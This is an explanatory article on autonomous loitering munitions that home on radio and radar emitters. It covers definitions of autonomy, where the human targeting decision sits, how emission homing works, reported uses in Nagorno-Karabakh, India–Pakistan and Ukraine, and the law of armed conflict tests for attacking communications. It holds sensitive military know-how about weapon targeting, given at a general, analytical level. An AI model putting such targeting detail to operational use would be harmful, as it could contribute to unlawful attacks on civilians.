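# Human control over lethal targeting in autonomous military systems that attack communications and command infrastructure

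## Targeting decisions, autonomy and human authorisation

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some of these weapons search for radio or radar transmissions and attack the device sending them, called an emitter. An emitter may be military or civilian, such as an air-defence radar, a headquarters' radio mast, a ship's navigation radar or a mobile-phone tower. Armed forces have strong reasons to attack some emitters but no right to attack others, so governments, lawyers and campaigners argue about where in such an attack a person must decide and how much that person has to know.

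### Why armed forces attack communications

Armed forces direct their units through command and communications infrastructure, which includes command posts, radio links, relays, networks and sensors. A commander and staff run a battle from a command post, often a few vehicles and tents or a borrowed building. Radio links connect it to the units below it and the headquarters above. Relays repeat signals that hills or distance would otherwise block, and networks carry orders and reports among many users. Sensors such as radars and observation aircraft supply the information the staff works from.

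An attacker who breaks these connections can weaken a force without destroying much of it. Gun crews who receive no target locations have little to fire at, and a battalion that never hears of its neighbour's retreat may hold a position it should have left. Losing an air-defence radar leaves the airspace above it open to enemy aircraft. Such attacks also have drawbacks for the attacker. Enemy commanders who cannot reach their units cannot order them to cease fire, and armies often share masts, cables and power supplies with civilians.

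The law of armed conflict permits attacks on an object only if it is a military objective, which means that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it would give a definite military advantage. The radio link of a field headquarters will normally meet that test, but it is hard to know whether a given emitter is such a link.

### The steps of an attack

In a hypothetical case, a brigade headquarters occupies farm buildings outside a village. Its staff talk to the battalions over a radio link whose antenna stands on a rise behind the farm. The opposing force attacks that link with a loitering munition, an unmanned aircraft that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. The attack follows five steps, which soldiers often call the kill chain.

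The first step is finding the target, when a receiver on the aircraft or elsewhere picks up transmissions from the direction of the farm. The next is identifying what is transmitting, and for whom. Software can compare the signal with a target profile, the stored description against which a weapon checks its sensor data. An intelligence officer can use a wider range of evidence, comparing the signal with photographs, earlier intercepts and reports from people nearby.

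In the decision step, someone settles whether to attack this object, at this time, with this weapon. Even if the antenna does serve the brigade, the officer must still judge whether its loss would bring a definite advantage today, who is living in the farm, whether the expected harm to them would be excessive, and whether a different time or weapon would spare them.

After the aircraft strikes, somebody has to assess the result. If the signal stops, the strike may have destroyed the transmitter, or the crew may have switched it off. The aircraft destroys itself in the strike, so the assessment depends on other sensors or on people.

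The decision to attack can come first in this sequence instead of third. Before launch, a commander can give general permission, for example to attack any emitter of a certain type in a particular valley until dark. The aircraft then finds, identifies and strikes targets without pausing for further approval. A person has still made a decision, but about a type of object, and before anyone knew which object the aircraft would hit.

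### Two definitions by function

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous weapons by what they do in the targeting sequence, as systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That wording dates from January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

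The other is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of governmental experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The experts have provisionally agreed to describe a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in any of those tasks. In November 2026 the treaty's member states decided to work out an instrument, but its legal status remains unsettled, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

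The rolling text covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets, while the directive refers only to selecting and engaging them. Read literally, the rolling text is narrower, because it would exclude a weapon that selects and engages targets but leaves identification to a person. The difference is small, however, because the Department of Defense defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement.

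Under the experts' rolling text, a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. A state therefore cannot avoid the category by arguing that an officer who loads a target profile has intervened. The directive has the same effect, because the words "once activated" and "further" exclude everything before activation from consideration.

The word "lethal" excludes fewer systems than one would expect. The GGE on LAWS included uses that only damage or destroy objects, so an aircraft that attacks an unattended antenna is still included. The directive applies to both lethal and non-lethal force, but it excludes unarmed aircraft, mines, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and cyber capabilities. It might therefore cover an aircraft that blew up the antenna, but it would not cover software that shut down the brigade's network from the inside.

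The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The system may track those targets, time its fire and home in on them by itself. A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of target, such as a model of tank. The classification of an attack by the loitering munition therefore depends on the officer's order. The attack is semi-autonomous if the officer picks out the transmitter on the rise behind the farm, even if nobody touches the controls after launch, but autonomous if the officer permits attacks on any radio relay of that type in the valley.

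The table applies both definitions to variants of the example. The classifications under the rolling text are inferences from its wording, which no court or treaty body has yet applied.

| What the unmanned aircraft does | Directive 3000.09 | Rolling text |
|---|---|---|
| Homes by itself on one transmitter that an officer has picked out | Semi-autonomous | Outside, because a person identified and selected the target |
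| Attacks any emitter that fits the profile, within a set area and time | Autonomous | Inside |
| Does the same while an operator watches and can stop it | Autonomous, in the "operator-supervised" subclass | Inside; the text has no separate class for supervised weapons |
| Carries no weapon and reports the transmitter's position to a gun crew | Outside the directive | Outside, so long as the crew selects the target |

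The boundary between the first two rows is not always clear. The Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm that a brigade launches against a particular tank formation. Reconnaissance saw the tanks together 20 minutes earlier, but they have scattered to seek cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. The same problem arises whenever a headquarters moves. If an officer selected one antenna and it has since moved, an aircraft searching for it can only look for something of the same type.

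Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, by Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this point about the directive's first edition, published in 2012. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli unmanned aircraft that its manufacturer openly calls autonomous. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours, uses ordinary software to compare the emissions it receives with a stored library of enemy radars, and attacks when it finds a match. Conversely, using machine learning to plot its own course to the farm, however advanced the software, does not make an aircraft an autonomous weapon, because the threshold concerns selecting and engaging targets.

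A British Ministry of Defence doctrine, since withdrawn, reserved the term "autonomous" for machines able to understand "higher-level intent" and to choose a course of action without human oversight. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a UK parliamentary inquiry in 2023, Tom Watts objected that this definition set a very high and possibly unattainable bar and differed from those of many other states. The Harpy, which matches signals against a list, would hardly have met it.

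A functional definition also has a weakness, because it requires agreement on what counts as "the system". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the White House order, argues that the software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Suppose such software picks the antenna, and a crew then launches a simple missile at the coordinates. Target selection and the warhead are then in separate components. The rolling text refers to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, which leaves more room to treat the software and missile as one system than a definition that covers only the missile.

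### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until a person approves, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks unless a person stops it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is active. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised ones.

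The labels have misled even senior officers. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said much the same about attacks on people. Both were mistaken, because the policy contained no such requirement and did not use the phrase "human in the loop", as CSIS pointed out the following year. The 2023 edition did not add the requirement.

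The labels also show only whether a person can approve or stop an attack, not what the person is deciding, with what knowledge, or when. An operator who sees a map marker reading "hostile emitter" and has a few seconds to press a key counts as in the loop. An officer might instead study a farm for two days, know whose antenna stands on the rise there, confine the aircraft to that rise for half an hour, and lose contact with it after launch. This officer counts as out of the loop, but has decided far more about the attack than the operator has. The officer's one disadvantage is not knowing what happens after launch, such as whether a family has returned to the farm.

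The same weapon can also be classified in different ways. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision on each potential target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that an aircraft that could be an autonomous weapon is semi-autonomous in practice because its users choose to restrain it. The directive only partly supports that reading. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the system "can" do, and for senior review it treats a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode as autonomous.

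Outsiders can seldom check whether a force has used a weapon in autonomous mode. A UN panel reported in 2021 that fighters in Libya had used Kargu-2 loitering munitions programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The Turkish manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Watts, who has used public material to catalogue the automated functions of many such weapons, argues that it is generally impossible to say whether a given system is autonomous, because outsiders cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike.

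### Three places for the human decision

It is more useful to ask what a person decides and at which point between planning and impact. There are three main possibilities.

Advance authorisation is a human decision before launch to permit attacks on a type of target within a set area and time. The commander in the example chooses the target profile, the valley and the hours, and the aircraft selects which antenna to hit. The Harpy's autonomous mode works this way. The commander's judgment has to be right for every emitter in the valley that might match the profile, including those nobody knew about.

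Strike approval permits an attack on one identified target. For example, an aircraft reports an antenna behind a farm, perhaps with a picture, and does not attack until an operator agrees. Approval can also come before launch, when an officer identifies that antenna from evidence gathered on the ground and sends a munition that homes on it unaided, though this decision relies on older information. Strike approval differs from advance authorisation more in what it covers than in when it is given, because it applies to a particular antenna rather than a type of antenna.

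A veto is a person's power to stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead. If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval will not strike, but one subject only to a veto will. This difference matters most when the operator is busy, tired or slow to understand the screen. Watts reports that as operators of air-defence systems moved from active control to passive supervision, they sometimes appeared to lose track of the situation and of how the system was choosing its targets.

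Armed forces can combine mission authorisation, strike approval and a veto. The maker of the Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition, says that its operators must approve each strike and can then "wave off" the attack if, for example, a civilian enters the area. Both the approval and the veto would normally fall under a broader authorisation for the mission.

### Two standards

Many states and campaigners favour a standard called meaningful human control, which requires people to keep real control over each use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted dozens of countries that had expressed interest in a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without such control.

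US policy requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave the people who command and operate them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes in describing a Senate committee's attempt to define it.

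The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems used both "judgement" and "control", writing of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The measures it lists to secure this include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, as well as timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism, but not approval of each strike.

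## How unmanned systems find and home on transmissions

Emission homing means guiding a weapon toward the source of a transmission. The weapon carries a receiver and sometimes a camera. As long as the target transmits, the weapon does not need an image of the target or its coordinates. Most such weapons attack air-defence radars. Armed forces call them anti-radiation weapons, where "radiation" means radio energy.

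### From signal to impact

An unmanned system homes on a transmission in four stages: it receives the signal, finds the direction it came from, compares it with a target profile, and steers toward the source. Errors can occur at any stage. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* makes the same point about autonomous weapons in general.

The receiver first picks up a mixture of all the signals within range, which near a town may include those from radars, army radios, mobile phones, broadcast masts and ships. It separates them and measures features of each, such as its strength and its pattern over time. Hills and buildings block some signals, and weak ones disappear into background noise. Where many devices transmit at once, the receiver may mistake two transmitters for one.

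Direction finding gives a bearing, a line from the receiver toward the source of a signal. The bearing doesn't give the distance, so the transmitter could be on the near side of a village or several kilometres beyond it. A weapon can fly along the line without knowing the distance, but a gun crew needs a position and has to combine bearings taken from different places to get one. Reflections cause errors because a signal that bounces off a hillside seems to come from the hillside.

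In the comparison stage, software checks the measured features against the target profile and returns a match or no match. A profile that is too narrow may miss a radar it should include, while one that is too loose matches devices that nobody meant to attack. Even an accurate profile can match the wrong radar, because manufacturers sell the same model to several countries, some of which may be neutral or allied.

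The weapon also steers by the bearing, updating it many times as it approaches and correcting its course until it reaches the antenna. It may drift toward the wrong device if two are close together, and it loses its guidance if the signal stops. Even when homing works, the weapon goes to the source of the signal regardless of who is there.

None of the four stages requires a person. People contribute beforehand, by choosing the profile, area and hours, or during the flight if the weapon has a data link and somebody is using it.

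### Why a receiver can outrange a radar

A radar sends out energy and detects the small part that an object reflects back. A receiver on that object needs only the outgoing signal to detect the radar.

Energy from a transmitter spreads over a sphere whose surface grows with the square of its radius, so the strength of the signal at a distance *R* is proportional to 1/*R*². An aircraft at that distance reflects some of the signal, and the reflection weakens by a further factor of 1/*R*² as it spreads out on its way back. The strength of the echo at the radar is therefore proportional to 1/*R*⁴. If the aircraft doubles its distance, the signal reaching it falls to a quarter, but the echo reaching the radar falls to a sixteenth.

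As the distance grows, the aircraft can enter a zone where it still detects the radar but the radar no longer detects it. The width of this zone depends on the equipment. There may be no such zone, because a radar usually has a much larger antenna than the aircraft and its designers know exactly what echo to look for. Hills and the curve of the earth limit how far each can detect the other.

The receiver has a longer range than the radar but provides less information. It detects only objects that transmit, whereas a radar can measure the distance to an object whether or not it transmits. Field radio signals also travel only one way, so anyone within range can pick them up, including people the sender did not intend to reach.

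### Why radios and command posts are harder to identify

An air-defence radar is comparatively easy to describe in a profile. It transmits strongly and repeatedly, often in patterns that few civilian devices share, and it is normally near the missiles it supports. Airports, ships and weather services also use radars, but an analyst can list most of these types in advance.

Radios give a receiver much less information. Armies, farmers, journalists and aid agencies all use commercial handsets, mobile networks and satellite terminals, and a handset produces the same kind of signal whoever is holding it. A radio operator may also speak for only a few seconds, which leaves the receiver with few measurements and little time to take a second bearing.

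The antenna may also be far from the people it serves. In the example of the brigade at the farm, the staff work indoors and the antenna stands on a rise behind them, but a cable or relay would allow it to be much farther away. A weapon that homes on the antenna might cut the link for an hour and leave the headquarters unharmed. It might also hit a relay beside a house whose occupants have no connection with the brigade.

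A command post is harder to identify than a type of device because it is a group of people doing a job, and no single transmission distinguishes it. Analysts infer its presence from several transmitters close together, vehicle traffic, photographs and the content of messages. *Russia's drone revolution heaps pressure on Ukrainian defenses*, a 2025 CNN report by Lister and Gak, includes an account of such work by the commander of a drone unit in Ukraine. His unit searched for antennas, satellite terminals and dugouts, and concluded that an elite Russian formation was present from launch points it had spotted and radio conversations it had intercepted. The report also quotes the military analyst Mick Ryan as saying that every headquarters is now "buried deep underground". If so, the antenna may be the only part that a sensor can detect.

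### When the emitter falls silent

A weapon that homes on a signal loses its guidance when the signal stops. Early anti-radiation missiles often missed when crews switched off their radars, because a missile in flight cannot wait for the signal to return. Later designs could store the radar's last estimated position and continue toward it, though the estimate might be poor and the radar might have moved.

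Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a loitering munition that closely resembles the Israeli Harpy, can reportedly break off its attack and resume circling if the target radar switches off, according to *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023). The catalogue also describes the Harpy NG, a later version of the Harpy that can be programmed to attack a secondary target or ditch in a set area if it fails to find the target its operator designated.

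These responses require different preparation by the people who plan the attack. Ditching requires a safe place to crash. For a secondary target, someone must have assessed a second object before launch, and that information will be older by the time the weapon arrives. If the weapon resumes circling, the next signal that fits the profile may come from the same radar, from the same radar after it has moved to a schoolyard, or from another radar of that type, and the profile alone does not distinguish between these cases.

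### From the Shrike to the Mini Harpy

Emission homing became a regular part of air warfare in Vietnam, where by Brookings' count the United States lost more than 200 aircraft to radar-guided surface-to-air missiles. From the mid-1960s, American aircraft carried the Shrike, a missile that homed on radar transmissions. Specialised crews known as Wild Weasels flew missions to find and attack the missile batteries. A person in the aircraft chose when to fire and at which radar, and the missile's flight was short.

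Loitering munitions also automated the search for targets. According to Brookings, the HARM, an American anti-radiation missile that succeeded the Shrike, has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation, while the Harpy can search for two and a half hours. The Harpy's manufacturer puts the figure at nine hours. Either is long enough for the Harpy to encounter radars that nobody knew about at launch. Brookings likens such weapons to airborne mines, since both wait in a place and respond to whatever has the right characteristics, although a loitering munition stops being a danger in the air when its flight ends.

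Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s. Watts and Bode list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users besides Israel. IAI later added two related weapons, the Harop and the Mini Harpy, and describes a different human role for each. The table draws on the brochures *HARPY* (2025) and *HAROP* (2025) and on IAI's product page for the Mini Harpy.

| Weapon | What guides it | Human role, in IAI's description | Advertised targets |
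|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Receiver for radar emissions | None after launch: "fully autonomous", "fire and forget" | Air-defence radars |
| Harop | Daylight and infrared camera | Operator in the loop, who can abort the attack | Command posts, supply depots, tanks, air defences, unmanned vessels |
| Mini Harpy | Both receiver and camera | Operator in the loop, or fully autonomous "as an option" | Emitting and non-emitting targets |

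The human role depends on the sensor. IAI (2017) made the same distinction when it launched a naval version of the Harop, calling the Harpy autonomous and the Harop a "man-in-the-loop" weapon. IAI's brochure mentions only a camera on the Harop, although writers often treat the two as variants of one weapon, and Watts and Bode class the Harop as an anti-radiation system. The Harop is the member of the family that IAI advertises by name against command posts, and by IAI's description it sends pictures to a person rather than homing on emissions. This fits the difficulty of writing a profile for a headquarters, although IAI does not give that as the reason.

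The Harop's brochure is less clear about the search. It describes a weapon that can seek, locate and identify targets in an area "without prior intelligence", but also one that a remote operator supervises. It is uncertain how much sorting the software does before the operator sees a picture.

IAI emphasized restraint when it announced the Mini Harpy in 2019. Janes reported that the system would give operators "control up to the last moment", including the power to stop an attack at any stage. In the same report, IAI executive Boaz Levy said that the weapon was for targets that "blink" for a few seconds, and that it destroys them within seconds of their appearance. An operator would have very little time to use the promised control. Watts and Bode cite an outside account that pairs the autonomous mode with the radar receiver and human guidance with the camera. Because the weapon has both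 modes, the US directive would treat it as autonomous for senior review.

All of this comes from marketing material, and a customer can impose stricter rules than the weapon's design requires. Whether sending a Harpy out to search is itself a human targeting decision is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the commander knew beforehand.

### Reported use in combat

Loitering munitions had their best-known success against air defences in 2020, when Azerbaijan fought Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. According to Brookings, Azerbaijan used them to remove Armenia's older air-defence systems and could then attack tanks and other heavy equipment with little risk. The Brookings account does not distinguish munitions that homed on a radar's signal from those that an operator guided by camera.

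The same uncertainty surrounds the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On 8 May, in the Press Information Bureau's *Pakistan’s Bid to Escalate Negated* (2025), the Indian government announced that its forces had attacked air-defence radars and systems at several places in Pakistan and "neutralised" one system at Lahore, but it did not name the weapon used. The BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* (2025) reports that Pakistan denied the losses and said it had shot down 25 Indian drones, reportedly Harops. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *India and Pakistan trade attacks amid risk of war between nuclear states* (2025), Pakistan's army spokesman acknowledged, however, that one drone had "managed to engage a military target near Lahore" and that four soldiers were injured.

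Later accounts differ over what India launched. Amoha Basrur, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, says that Harops attacked four air-defence sites and destroyed one radar. The Diplomat (2025) lists both Harops and Harpys among the aircraft that India sent across the border. If a Harop hit the radar and worked as IAI describes, an operator looked at a picture and chose that target, whereas a Harpy would have selected it by matching a signal to a profile. The wreckage of a radar looks much the same in both cases, and neither government has published evidence that would show which weapon hit it.

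In Ukraine, both armies hunt the people and equipment that control drones, partly by tracking radio signals. Russia's best-known unit for this is Rubicon, a drone organisation that the defence ministry set up in August 2024. Its detachments now have an authorised strength of 474, including two radio reconnaissance teams, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Forces News reports that Rubicon intercepts the signals of Ukrainian drone operators and then hunts down their positions.

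The analyst Rob Lee said in RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops* (2025) that one Ukrainian brigade had reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. A battalion commander in another brigade told Lister and Gak that his unit lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment within a week of Rubicon's arrival. RFE/RL also cites figures from the tracking site LostArmour that put radar, communications and electronic warfare systems at about 15 percent of Rubicon's strikes, though the site is pro-Kremlin, which is a reason for caution about its numbers.

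Ukraine attacks the same kinds of target. In late August 2026, its General Staff reported strikes on a drone command post in Donetsk Oblast and an electronic warfare system in Crimea (Hodunova, 2026, *Ukraine strikes Russian drone sites, command posts in occupied territories*). In November, it reported hitting four drone control posts in one day, including one of Rubicon's (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*). In both cases, the General Staff was still assessing the damage.

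In these accounts from Ukraine, radio teams help to locate a crew, and other soldiers then attack it, often with drones that a pilot steers by video. None of the accounts describes a weapon that homed on the transmission itself. The signal is used to find the target, and a person can still look at the target before impact, though a pilot can misread the picture or may see only an antenna among trees. The public reports of strikes on command posts in Ukraine are therefore poor evidence that machines are selecting such targets by their emissions.

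### What a match establishes

*Target profiles* (2020), by the British weapons policy campaign group Article 36, distinguishes two ways of applying force. A gunner fires a shell at a place and time, a "where and when", that a person has connected with a target. A weapon with a target profile applies force to a "what", and sensor data determine the place and time.

A target profile can include things the weapon was not meant to hit, as landmines show. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under more than about 10 kilograms of pressure. It is meant for soldiers, but its profile includes anything heavy enough, such as a child or a goat. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, but a bus can set it off as well as a troop carrier. Article 36 makes the same point about a weapon that targets the heat of vehicle engines, because a commander may intend to hit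 armoured vehicles but civilian vehicles also fit the profile. Commanders must control where and when a weapon operates more tightly if its profile is cruder.

A radio signal has far more detail than a weight, so a good library of radar signals excludes a great many devices, but the library only describes transmissions. The Harpy's receiver can establish that a signal from a certain direction resembles one on file, although IAI writes that the Harpy "identifies" enemy radars. The people who compiled the file and chose the area decided which radars to treat as enemy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers this reliance on general profiles the central problem with autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) argues that a person who activates such a weapon cannot know beforehand whom or what it will hit, or precisely when and where.

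A commander can greatly reduce that uncertainty by learning which emitters are in the area and keeping the flight short. But the match still identifies only a signal. Whether the device is a military objective, and whether attacking it would be lawful at that moment, depends on who is using it, for what purpose, and who is nearby.

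## What a signal cannot show about a target

The main rules on what an armed force may attack are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty usually called Additional Protocol I. Anyone planning an attack must determine whether the object is a military objective (Article 52), whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive (Article 51), and whether the attacker has taken all feasible precautions (Article 57). The United States has not ratified the protocol, but lawyers generally accept its definition of a military objective as customary law, which binds every state.

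### Whether the object is a military objective

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its "nature, location, purpose or use" contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

A signal is good evidence of an object's nature. Almost no one except an army operates radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, so identifying one by its transmissions provides most of what the first test requires. A signal is weaker evidence of use, because soldiers and civilians often have the same radios. "Purpose" means intended future use, which a receiver cannot detect.

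The second test depends on the state of the fighting. Destroying a radar beside an airfield may offer a clear advantage while the attacker plans to send aircraft past it, and none after the attacker drops that plan, even though the radar's transmissions stay the same.

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) recommend that states limit weapons with automated targeting to objects that are military objectives by nature, as the ICRC also proposes. This would allow attacks on most air-defence radars but not on mobile-phone masts, whose status depends on their use. But in *Loitering munitions* (2023), an article based on the same research, Bode and Watts note that early models such as the Harpy searched for radars, while newer ones such as Russia's Lancet-3 can attack objects that may not be military by nature. Most manufacturers of the newer weapons say that a person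 must authorise each strike.

Article 52 also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. The article does not name communications equipment, but its list only gives examples, and a village phone mast is normally civilian too. The rule helps only if somebody notices the doubt, but matching software turns a partial resemblance into a match or no match, using a threshold that someone may have set months earlier with other emitters in mind.

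The protocol gives no figure for how certain an attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold, which they say does not reflect how armed forces select targets. If they are right, a fixed matching score cannot replace the legal judgment. If a radar seems to be guiding a missile at an aircraft, the pilot may attack the radar on weaker evidence than a planner would need to attack a mast in a quiet town.

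### Whether the harm would be excessive

Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A signal can help an attacker estimate the advantage. If the profile identifies a particular model of radar, an analyst knows roughly what that radar can do and what its loss would mean for the enemy. But the signal provides almost no information about the expected civilian harm. Phones transmitting nearby would suggest that people are present, but would not show how many there are or whether they are soldiers.

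An attacker can identify a command post correctly and still not know who is beside it. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, a committee's 2000 review of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, gives an example. On the night of 13 May 1999, NATO aircraft dropped ten bombs near the Kosovo village of Korisa. NATO said its intelligence had identified a military camp and command post there, and that the pilot saw the outlines of vehicles before attacking. As many as 87 civilians died, most of them refugees. NATO continued to describe the target as legitimate.

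Weighing such deaths against a military advantage is difficult because the two have no common unit. The ICTY committee gave two easy cases. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because people in it are knitting socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even though a farmer is ploughing nearby. In closer cases, the committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably disagree, and it suggested the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard. It left open which kinds of harm an attacker has to count.

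Article 51 separately prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Whether using a weapon that searches for emissions breaks this rule depends largely on where it flies. If the only transmitters in a stretch of desert are the enemy's air-defence radars, a commander who sends the weapon there is directing it at those radars. Over a busy port, the same commander might not know which object the weapon would hit.

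### Whether the attacker has taken precautions

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, give a warning if circumstances permit, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. The ICTY committee called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". Commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify them. What counts as feasible remains controversial, as the ICRC notes, and may depend on the importance of the target and the urgency of destroying it.

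Signal analysis can rule out many devices, show that a radar has moved, or prompt a search for better evidence. Relying on a signal alone is harder to defend if a camera or a recent photograph is available. It may be lawful for a pilot tracked by a missile radar, who has seconds to act and few other sources of information. A signal does little to help a commander choose a less harmful method, such as jamming a link instead of bombing it, or waiting until a building is empty.

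Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. On that reading, software could one day verify targets lawfully, but it would still need information about a device's use and surroundings that the transmission does not contain.

Additional checks add little if they all rely on the same information. On 7 May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because an American intelligence officer using a map technique that gives only approximate positions had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military procurement office. Reviewers then checked the target against databases, none of which held the embassy's correct location, in what the ICTY committee called a "circular process". An intelligence officer began to suspect a mistake, but the warning never reached the senior managers who might have stopped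 the strike. Comparing a transmission twice with the same library of radars would be circular in the same way, although signals played no part in the Belgrade error.

### Masts, broadcasters and other shared equipment

The law has no separate category for equipment that soldiers and civilians share. It is a military objective if it meets both tests in Article 52, and otherwise it is civilian. The ICTY committee wrote that opinions may differ about how the tests apply to communications systems. It also warned attackers against relying on categories such as "government ministries", because "a general label is insufficient" and each component has to qualify. A target profile is also a general label, since it covers every device that transmits in a certain way.

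A mobile-phone mast may carry a company commander's orders and a call for an ambulance in the same minute. The military use can make the mast a lawful target if its loss would hamper the company and the calls would not pass to the next mast. The mast transmits in much the same way with or without the army's calls, so the attacker has to learn about the military use from other evidence, such as intercepted messages or prisoners. The harm is also difficult to estimate, because people may die when they cannot call for help, and lawyers disagree about how far an attacker must count such indirect deaths.

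*Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-associated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, suggests precautions for cyber attacks that would also make sense before bombing a communications mast. They include assessing how military and civilian networks connect, what secondary effects an attack might have, and which networks serve specially protected objects such as hospitals.

The status of a satellite terminal can change when its user changes. A terminal on the roof of a house is probably a military objective while a drone crew works inside. If the crew leaves and a clinic moves in, the terminal becomes civilian, although its signal may be identical.

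An airport radar guides airliners, but an air force may also use its data to direct fighters, and that use may make the radar a lawful target. A target profile limited to military models would miss it, while a looser profile would also match airport radars that have no military use. Destroying one of those could endanger passengers in the air.

Hospitals and aid agencies often use ordinary radios. The protocol provides for distinctive signals that identify medical units and transports, and Article 38 prohibits their misuse. These signals protect only those who have the equipment to send them, and only from attackers whose receivers recognise them. An aid agency's compound may also have several radios, a satellite terminal and frequent vehicle traffic, which are among the signs analysts use to identify a command post.

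Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives. According to *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017), this duty of defenders receives much less attention than the duties of attackers. An army that fixes a military relay to a block of flats may well breach this duty, but the attacker must still count the residents when judging whether the harm would be excessive.

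### The bombing of Serbian state television

At 2.20 a.m. on 23 April 1999, NATO bombed the central studio of the state broadcaster, Radio Televisija Srbije (RTS), in the middle of Belgrade. The ICTY committee estimated that between 10 and 17 people died. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* reports that technicians and production staff were working in the building. The studio was NATO's intended target, so the dispute is about whether NATO was entitled to attack it.

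NATO gave two main reasons for bombing the Serbian state broadcaster, RTS. The first was that Yugoslavia's military and civilian communications formed a single network. Officials described more than 100 radio relay sites connected by commercial telephone lines, military cable, fibre optics and microwave links. They said the RTS building had a large satellite dish and that the army and special police used RTS facilities as relays. The second reason was that RTS broadcast propaganda, which NATO called part of the machinery that kept President Slobodan Milošević in power. Two weeks before the bombing, NATO had indicated that it would attack television studios unless they carried six hours of Western news a day.

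The ICTY committee found the attack legally acceptable insofar as NATO was trying to disrupt military communications. It doubted that stopping propaganda could by itself justify an attack, because weakening public support for a government is unlikely to produce a concrete and direct military advantage. It concluded that stopping propaganda was a secondary aim, and judged the number of deaths high but not clearly disproportionate.

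That judgment depended on how the committee measured the advantage. RTS reportedly resumed broadcasting within hours, and General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, later said that NATO had known the broadcaster had alternatives. The committee therefore compared the deaths with the value of attacking the whole command network, rather than a few hours' interruption. Judging each strike alone might make a network with enough spare links immune from attack, because no single link would matter much. But crediting every strike with part of a campaign's value makes it easier to justify killing people at almost any relay.

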